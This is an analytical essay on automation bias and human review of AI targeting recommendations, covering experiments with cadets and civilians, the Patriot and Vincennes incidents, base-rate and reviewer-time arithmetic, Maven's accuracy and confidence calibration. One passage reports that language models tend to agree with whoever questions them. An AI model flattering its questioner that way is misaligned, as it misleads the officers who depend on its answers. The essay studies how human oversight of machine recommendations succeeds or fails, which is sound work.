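Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to say whether it belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

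After a participant's first answer, a supposed team member usually offered advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

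Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. They scored each participant on AI knowledge, experience and familiarity. They estimated that someone with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. This chance rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

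These figures fit the theory, but they measure how often people changed their answers, which is not a mistake when the advice is right. The fall in switching among the highest scorers also rests on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The 16 per cent figure corresponds to a score of 1 on the overall scale, which runs from 0 to 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the published coefficients give a chance of switching of about 19 per cent. By the same coefficients, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31, so for most of the sample the fitted curve links more knowledge of AI with more switching. The unadjusted averages, however, peak earlier, near the typical score.

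An appendix provides better evidence that knowledge helps. It compares changes of answer that corrected a mistake with those that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. Those with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to take advice.

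Telling participants that the AI had been through extensive testing made them only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers after its advice, half the effect of making the picture harder. People who generally distrusted AI hardly reacted to the description at all. Participants' own skill mattered more than the description. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

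The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public, but the later study of cadets gives such a reason.

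### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier public sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, and only when the adviser was an AI.

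| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| The same, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 | 229 |
| The same, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two pairs of percentages for wrong advice differ mainly because they use different denominators. In 100 rounds with AI advice, the advice is right in about 50 and cannot mislead anyone in those. If a group follows the wrong advice in 9 of the other 50, its error rate is 9 per cent of all rounds but 18 per cent of the rounds in which the error was possible. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted the higher pair for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, but this changed little. Halving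 the number of rounds without these adjustments gives 18.0 and 7.8 per cent. The higher pair is the better measure of how people respond to a bad recommendation.

Even those two figures probably understate the difference between the groups. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts a participant only if the first answer was right. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets probably had more right answers to change, yet they changed fewer. The estimate for the cadets is rough because it depends on just 20 errors, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) does not overlap with the civilians' (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

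The cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. For the civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to the cadets. (The paper's tables give higher switching rates than its text, without explanation, but the cadets switch less in both.)

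Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, since a tested system ought to be more reliable. In the experiment, however, the systems labelled as tested were no more reliable, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random regardless of the label. Reacting to a label is wise only if the label is true, so a staff officer who hears that a targeting tool has passed its tests would also need to know who tested it and whether they did so in the conditions where it will be used, such as snow or desert.

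### What the aversion figure counts

Because of how Kahn and colleagues define aversion, their figures do not support two of their conclusions. The first is that people were far more likely to dismiss right advice than to accept wrong advice. The second is that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms. The same definition is why the last row of the table seems to show that both groups rejected good advice almost half the time.

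The analysis counts a participant as averse whenever the AI's advice was right and the participant did not switch answers. A cadet who correctly says that an aircraft is friendly, and keeps that answer when the AI agrees, is therefore counted as averse despite having rejected nothing. The number of rounds confirms that the analysis includes such cases. The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, or 3,510 in all, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The 1,592 rounds in the table must therefore be roughly all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI and the participant agreed.

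By a rough calculation, nearly nine in ten of the cases that count as aversion would be rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they received right advice 258 times, kept their first answer in 229 of those rounds and switched in 29. If their first answers were as good as in practice, they were already right in about 199 of the 258 rounds and wrong in about 59. They would then have refused good advice they needed in only about 30 rounds, roughly half of the times they needed it.

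The same calculation for the civilians suggests that they rejected good advice about 80 per cent of the time when they needed it. If so, the cadets were less averse as well as less biased, a difference that does not show in the nearly identical figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. But the calculation uses practice scores in place of first answers, and a dozen more or fewer rounds with correct advice would change the cadets' result considerably. The researchers could settle the matter by counting only the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own answers.

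### How far the result reaches

The comparison cannot show what made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The academy selects its students and trains them in military decisions as well as in AI, and all of its cadets expect to become officers. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of AI, but the gap could still affect how readily people believe an AI's advice. The cadets were also all American, while the civilians came from nine countries, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part.

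The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that a wing tip is square needs no special attitude to AI to ignore an algorithm that labels it round. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. Their adjusted analysis also found no effect of participants' background in AI on the rate of automation bias. This weakens the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI, and it does not support the curve that Horowitz and Kahn had found.

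The task differed greatly from targeting work. Participants decided alone, within seconds, and wrong answers had no consequences. An analyst may have minutes or hours, but may also have a superior waiting, and the decision may kill people. The experiment tested only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. It could not test whether people miss things that a system fails to flag, because every participant looked at the picture and answered before the advice arrived. Answering first may also have reduced bias, since people who have already committed to an answer are less likely to adopt the machine's without thinking.

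The study is still better evidence than assumption, and its findings are consistent with experiments by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, which found no automation bias among Israeli military personnel. Horowitz was cautious about applying the result to serving troops, telling Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, older officers and the other services, and to study teams, where orders and colleagues also influence how much a person trusts a machine.

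### What officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a survey experiment with more senior officers, who were attending the Army and Naval War Colleges to prepare for senior command. He used a conjoint design, in which a researcher describes imaginary systems, varies several of their features at random, and works out from the answers which features matter. *Trust but verify*, his account of the method for the Modern War Institute, lists nine features covering how a force uses the system, what results it produces and who oversees it.

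*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that officers trusted AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions more if it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left a person with some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and international oversight increased their trust. Lushenko concludes that these results contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. In research on battlefield AI, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that service members generally doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a power of similar strength.

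These officers had sensible criteria, but the survey measured their opinions of systems described on paper. An officer may want precision and human control and still accept the fortieth recommendation of a night shift without looking at it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can also approve systems they do not trust, which he calls a serious problem. This is not automation bias in the psychological sense, because the officer's doubts may be justified. However, someone further down the chain of command may take the approval as evidence that the system is reliable.

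Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. He notes that people may form this expectation by watching others use the system, and that military leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. Neither he nor Kahn and colleagues tested how the influence of peers and leaders changes the way a person responds to a particular piece of advice.

### Reliable systems and rare mistakes

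Over-reliance can increase as systems improve. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 labels and found no mistake has good reason to trust the next one and little reason to spend two minutes checking it. If that label is the first wrong one, the analyst is likely to miss it. Better systems do not necessarily cause more errors overall, because they also give their users fewer wrong answers to follow.

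The aircraft-identification experiments provide little evidence about this effect. About half of the advice was wrong, and participants received no feedback in the real rounds, so they never experienced relying on a system that was right week after week.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system fired at all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, which the US Army identifies as a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined the system's performance in a report that remains classified. According to the published summary, one aircraft appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the other appeared as a ballistic missile.

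Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days the Board considered, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But it fired at only nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven targets were friendly, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 per cent of engagements. Crews needed to know both how rarely the system misidentified a friendly aircraft and how likely a target was to be friendly once the system had declared it hostile. A crew that knew only the first figure could trust an alert far too much.

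The Board describes Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and says its operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers planned for, when a crew that stopped to question each target might be overwhelmed. It was poorly suited to Iraq, where missiles were rare and many friendly aircraft were flying. The Board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

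Patriot is often cited as an example of automation bias, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air defence as one of its case studies. The term fits if it covers organisations as well as individuals, as the paper's definition does. But a crew that relies on the software because instructors taught it to do so is following its training. Teaching crews about cognitive bias would do little good if the procedure were still to let the system fire.

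Misplaced trust was not the only cause. Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Board found that this system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. The links that should have let Patriot batteries compare their data with data from other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". An operator who doubted the software would often have had no independent source to check it against. The Board also warns that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

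### What Aegis showed the crew of the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. Crootof disagrees with Kahn and colleagues about whether the crew deferred to the ship's Aegis combat system or rejected its output. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports neither version. Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but it could not identify their type. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote in his endorsement of the findings that this was "still a matter for human judgment".

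A member of the crew labelled Flight 655 an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran also flew. As the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield, an operator selected it on his console and requested its identification signal. His device did not follow the airliner automatically. It stayed set to the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator connected that signal with the airliner and reported an F-14. The ship's main system never recorded a military signal from Flight 655, only a type of code that airliners use and military aircraft can also send.

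Most of the crew believed the report once it had gone round the control room. One officer stood up and told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. In the last minute before the launch, another crew member repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The system's recordings show that it was climbing steadily and was above 12,000 feet, at about 380 knots. The captain's chief air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the spoken reports without checking it. He later told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable.

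Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort what they see to fit it. Several of the crew also misremembered the airliner's altitude at launch as about 7,800 feet. The recordings show that it reached that height only after the missiles had hit it, as it was falling.

The crew therefore overlooked accurate data, but calling this algorithm aversion is a stretch, because Aegis gave no recommendation for them to reject. They trusted one another more than their instruments. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats, and less than four minutes passed between the captain's first warning of a possible threat and his decision to fire. The equipment contributed too, because the large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude. Crowe recommended changing the displays so that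 a commander could find vital information faster.

The inquiry concluded that if the captain had used only the data from the system, he "might not have engaged". Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that report probably didn't decide the matter, because a climbing aircraft could still attack, and even without the F-14 label the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". The Navy was investigating its own ship, so its view that nobody was negligent should be treated with some caution. The recordings of height, speed and signals are solid evidence.

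Writing as the Navy's chief historian, Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War* that the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The 1988 inquiry found no such mix-up and could not explain the reports of a descent. But its timeline shows that an operator briefly opened track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. If Cox is right, the crew trusted accurate information about the wrong aircraft, and the system's track numbering helped cause the mistake.

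Cox also describes an officer who did defer to Aegis, David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides. His radar was less capable, but it showed the aircraft climbing gradually, and he detected none of the emissions he would have expected from a fighter. He concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis was giving its crew a better picture than his own. The inquiry confirms that Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane, but its published text does not give his reason for staying silent.

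## How much a human check adds to a machine recommendation

Whether a person should defer to a machine, as Carlson did with Aegis, or overrule it depends on how often each is right, how common real targets are, and whether the same thing could mislead them both. Armed forces have published few of these numbers, but invented ones can show how the arithmetic works.

### When real targets are rare

Suppose a detector scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military, and that it flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

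| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags, about 16 per cent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of civilian vehicles, but there are so many of them that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

Pollanen (2026) sets out the general rule in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of tools that predict which defendants will commit violent crimes while awaiting trial. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the share of real cases a tool flags divided by the share of other cases it flags. For the vehicle detector, this is 90 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 9. Before the scan, the odds that a vehicle is military are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49 for a flagged vehicle, which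 is the same 16 per cent probability.

The likelihood ratio would have to be 49 for half the flags to be right, and 441 for 90 per cent to be right. At 441, a detector that still found 180 of the military vehicles could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 civilian ones. Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. Recognising a launcher is easier than predicting who will commit a crime, so a good vision model may have a far higher ratio. Inferring from someone's contacts whether he belongs to an armed group is much more like pretrial prediction.

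Pollanen shows, in a simplified model, that heavy policing lowers the best accuracy a tool that flags people can reach, because innocent people in heavily policed areas collect more of the recorded "risk factors". Something similar could happen in a town that an armed group governs, where a doctor or a shopkeeper may have many fighters among his phone contacts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calculates that if a force requires more matching criteria before it flags anyone, wrongful flags fall very quickly, but the system also misses more of the people it is looking for.

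The same detector can be trustworthy in one place and nearly useless in another, depending on what share of the objects there are military. Manson told Bateman that some US planners would accept less accurate algorithms in a war at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave and almost everything left would be hostile (Bateman and Manson). If half of the 10,000 objects were military, the detector would flag 4,500 of the military objects and 500 of the others, so 90 per cent of its flags would be right.

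People interpreting a positive result often overlook how rare the condition is. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of breast-cancer screening. If a test detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, and 1 per cent of the women tested have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for this figure often answer 80 per cent. An officer who hears that a detector finds 90 per cent of launchers could similarly assume that a flag on his screen has a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher.

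A human check can add a great deal. Suppose a reviewer examines separate evidence for each of the 1,160 flagged vehicles, and approves 90 per cent of the military ones and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. That leaves 162 military vehicles and 98 civilian ones, so 62 per cent of the approvals are right. A second independent check of the same quality raises this to about 94 per cent, although the force has by then missed 54 of the 200 real targets. These gains disappear if the check does not distinguish between the two groups, as when Israeli operators reportedly confirmed only that a person marked by Lavender was male.

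### Minutes per target

Keeping ten reviewers on duty round the clock takes at least 30 people working eight-hour shifts. This provides 14,400 person-minutes a day, so if they have 1,000 targets to review each day, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each. That time has to cover opening the file, finding a recent image and writing down the result. If two people must look at every target, each person has about seven minutes.

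Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 35 through, a difference of 25 wrongful attacks a day. Reviewers also reject some good targets, and if they rejected 5 per cent of the other 950, they would lose about 48. These rates are invented. Real ones would depend on the reviewers' time, skill and attitude to the machine. Attitudes differed between the cadets and civilians whom Kahn and colleagues compared.

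Targeting volumes in real operations have grown quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that when the 18th Airborne Corps was helping Ukraine in 2022, it sent 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent almost three and a half hours on each target on the 70-target days and 54 minutes on the busiest day. On the first day of the war with Iran, when US forces struck about 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. GZERO Media puts Maven's capacity with language models at 5,000 targets a day, which would leave less than three minutes for each.

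The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is higher still. If the 20 soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell did nothing but review, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision. Some decisions to dismiss a target take less than that, which would leave more time for the rest.

When a machine recommends plans, there can be too many for a person to review them all. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-management problems in an hour (U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). At ten seconds a solution, a person would need nearly 17 hours to read one company's output. In practice, a staff would have to look only at the few options the program ranked highest, and would never see a better plan ranked 200th.

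Supporters of faster targeting can fairly reply that reviewers need not divide their time equally. If 800 of the 1,000 files are straightforward and take three minutes each, the staff have an hour for each of the other 200. But this helps only if the errors are mostly in the files that look difficult. An old database entry may be wrong and still look straightforward because it has a precise address and a tidy description.

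### Errors that the reviewer shares

People often estimate the value of a check by multiplying error rates. If the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors, then 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so 10 wrong targets in 1,000 get through. This is correct only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss the machine's errors than any others. In general, the correct multiplier is the chance that the reviewer misses an error *given that the machine has made it*.

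Suppose 20 of the 50 errors come from a database that the reviewers also consult. They look up the building, find the same wrong entry and approve the target. However careful they are, they can catch at most the other 30 errors.

| Share of visible errors that reviewers catch | Errors that pass if all 50 are visible | Errors that pass if 20 are in the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 41 |
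| 80% | 10 | 26 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

If 20 of the 50 errors come from a database that reviewers also rely on, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the other 30 miss 26 in total, or 52 per cent. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and pass review is then 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.026, or 2.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if reviewers could catch 80 per cent of all errors. Doubling the number of reviewers would not remove the 20 database errors, but comparing every file with a recent image might catch some of them. If this caught 80 per cent of them, the number of missed errors would fall to 10. The strike on the school in Minab reportedly resulted from an error of this kind, an outdated record.

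Some machine errors are easy for people to catch. Maven's early algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), *The Economist*'s review of Manson's book. An analyst who opens the picture will reject a flying bus at once. Errors like this are one reason Amoroso and colleagues want people as a safeguard. For such errors, the naive multiplication may even underestimate the value of the check.

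Other errors are more plausible. A Breaking Defense (2026) report on a later Air Force experiment mentions earlier tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. As developers remove the absurd mistakes, a larger share of the rest will probably be mistakes that people would also make, such as taking a good decoy for a real target or missing a well-camouflaged truck. Reviewers might then catch a smaller share of the errors even as the total falls.

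### When the operator and the machine disagree

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, an operator does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- The machine is right and the operator wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases.
- The operator is right and the machine wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent of cases.

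They therefore disagree in 26 per cent of cases. The machine is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69 per cent, so it is the better choice when someone must choose between them.

A force deciding whether to attack should weigh how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as how likely it is. Suppose there are 1,000 objects, half of them real targets. If the force attacks everything the machine calls a target, it hits 450 real targets and 50 other objects. If it also requires the operator to agree, it hits 360 real targets and 10 other objects. Requiring agreement prevents 40 wrongful attacks but misses 90 more real targets, so it is worthwhile if one wrongful attack is worse than missing 2.25 targets. Most people would accept that trade when the wrong object is a family's car and the missed target is a supply truck that analysts may find again tomorrow, but it is harder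 to accept when the missed target is a missile on its way to a city.

The harm from a miss also depends on where it happens. Manson was told that an algorithm's miss at sea hits water, while a miss in a city hits civilians (Hendrix). The law supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 31 per cent chance that the machine is wrong is hard to call anything but doubt.

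The figure of 69 per cent is misleading when targets are rare, because it averages two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the operator is right about 80 per cent of the military vehicles and 80 per cent of the civilian ones.

| Machine | Operator | Military | Civilian | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 144 | 196 | 42% |
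| Target | Not a target | 36 | 784 | 4% |
| Not a target | Target | 16 | 1,764 | 1% |
| Not a target | Not a target | 4 | 7,056 | Less than 0.1% |

The machine is right in 69 per cent of disagreements, mainly because it correctly clears 1,764 civilian vehicles that the operator suspects. When it flags a vehicle as a target and the operator objects, it is right only 4 per cent of the time. If operators were told to trust the machine because it is usually right in disagreements, they would treat these vehicles as targets even though 96 per cent are civilian. Even when the machine and the operator both call a vehicle a target, they are wrong more often than right, so the force would need further evidence before attacking.

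It is better to let either the person or the machine stop an attack when one of them detects signs of civilians, because missing a civilian does more harm than raising a false alarm. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed, after 40 seconds, a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. A false alarm from such software usually causes a short delay. A correct alarm helps only if the crew can still stop the attack.

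All these calculations assume that the operator forms his own view. If he sees the machine's answer before he looks at the evidence, he may agree partly because he has seen it, and the figures for agreement are too optimistic.

### How accurate the systems have been

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, and Maven's training data emphasised deserts, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

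This was better than in Somalia, where Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after analysts had begun to find it useful. But a single success rate does not separate missed objects from false detections, and the vehicle example requires both numbers. If the 2024 rates applied to the same objects, and Maven's errors were unrelated to the analysts' errors, analysts would have been right in about four-fifths of their disagreements with Maven.

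Manson's 2026 book adds detail, mostly about earlier models. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, and an analyst who took 30 seconds to reject each one would need more than eight hours.

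Suppliers have retrained Maven's models many times and computer vision has improved, so the current versions are probably more accurate than these figures suggest, but the Pentagon has not shown by how much. A policy paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) concluded that the department did not appear to be developing the tools it needed to assess the accuracy of its AI systematically.

The Ukrainian drone company Aero Center leaves the decision to strike to an operator. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. Many of Iran's fixed military sites may be targets of that kind.

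A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

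This detection would count as successful object recognition, because there was a vehicle. But the attackers also had to know who was inside, and more accurate vehicle recognition would not have helped with that. Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, but this does not show that the software caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed at the same time.

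Machines have done much better in some recent tests of planning. In DASH 3, seven teams tested tools that generated courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the aircraft to support it. An Air Force article says that the tools worked in under a minute and that the best machine solutions were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", while people took about 19 minutes and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

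The results compare the best machines with typical people, in a simulation where staff introduced the weather by hand. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The results also concern making plans rather than checking them. Someone who can produce a valid plan only half the time under pressure may be much better at spotting the flaw in somebody else's. If people are also poor at checking plans, letting them overrule the tool freely would make the results worse. They might then do better to check the facts the tool used, such as whether the target was valid.

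Accuracy can also change from one version to the next. In DASH 2, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. An error rate measured on an earlier version may therefore be wrong for the software a staff is using now.

### What a confidence score means

Vision models usually give each label a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.9". The score is calibrated if it matches how often such labels are right, so about 90 of every 100 labels scored 0.9 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident. Calibrated scores would solve much of the problem of dividing reviewers' time, because staff could pass quickly over the most reliable labels and spend an hour on the doubtful ones.

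In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). Developers had trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at an angle, then used it to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Reviewers who used its confidence scores to decide what to check would have given most of its mistakes too little scrutiny.

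A typical image classifier compares an image with patterns it learned in training and divides its confidence among the labels it was trained on. It may have no label for unfamiliar objects, so an odd shape can still receive a high score for the closest label. Snow, jungle or a new camera angle can therefore reduce accuracy without reducing confidence. Hendrix's interview with Manson gives a simpler example of changed conditions, in which spray on a drone boat's lens sometimes stopped an algorithm from tracking a ship.

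Scores can also mislead when the objects look exactly as they did in training but are rarer. Suppose developers calibrate a model on test images, half of which show launchers. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a launcher. If only 2 per cent of the vehicles in the field are launchers, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, so labels with that score are right about 16 per cent of the time. Developers use many pictures of a rare target because the model needs examples to learn from, but they then have to correct the scores before anyone uses them.

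von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to a related fault. They asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. One version of the system had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the advice, and it reinforced their tendency to ignore how rare dengue is. With the balanced version, their judgement could improve over time. This was a small online study of laypeople, so it is only suggestive about intelligence analysts.

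A staff that finds a tool's scores overconfident can recalibrate them, for example by relabelling 0.9 as 0.25, but someone must first establish which labels are correct in a sample from the place where the force is operating. The lower score gives reviewers a reason to look harder, but Pollanen proves that rescaling which keeps the scores in the same order does not help a tool separate real cases from false ones, such as launchers from decoys. A model that gave each of the 10,000 vehicles a score of 2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 200 military ones. Amoroso and colleagues add that even a well-measured average does not predict what a system will do in a particular case.

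Language models often produce fluent summaries without a confidence score. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text, and its accuracy needs testing like that of any other output. Manson told Bateman that models tend to agree with the questioner, so an officer who asks whether a building is a headquarters may get a different answer from one who asks what the building is. One possible safeguard she mentioned is to have the model check its answer before giving it. This may catch slips, but the model is likely to repeat any error that comes from its training or source documents.

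Asking a model the same question several times is a rough test of overconfidence. The models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear-policy benchmark often changed their answers when asked again. Conflicting answers are a good reason to distrust a confident tone, but matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from one model and may all contain the same mistake. In DASH 3, the Air Force team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs), but its leader, Colonel John Ohlund, still warned of the risk from language models not trained on military jargon and acronyms.

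## When human approval stops being control

A human check catches mistakes only if the person doing it can reject a recommendation for a good reason. Suppose software scores a man 83 out of 100 for likely membership of an armed group, and an officer must approve or reject him as a target. The officer controls the decision only if he can notice a mistake in the file and change his answer because of it. That depends on what he knows, how much time he has and what his superiors let him do.

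### What the approver must be able to do

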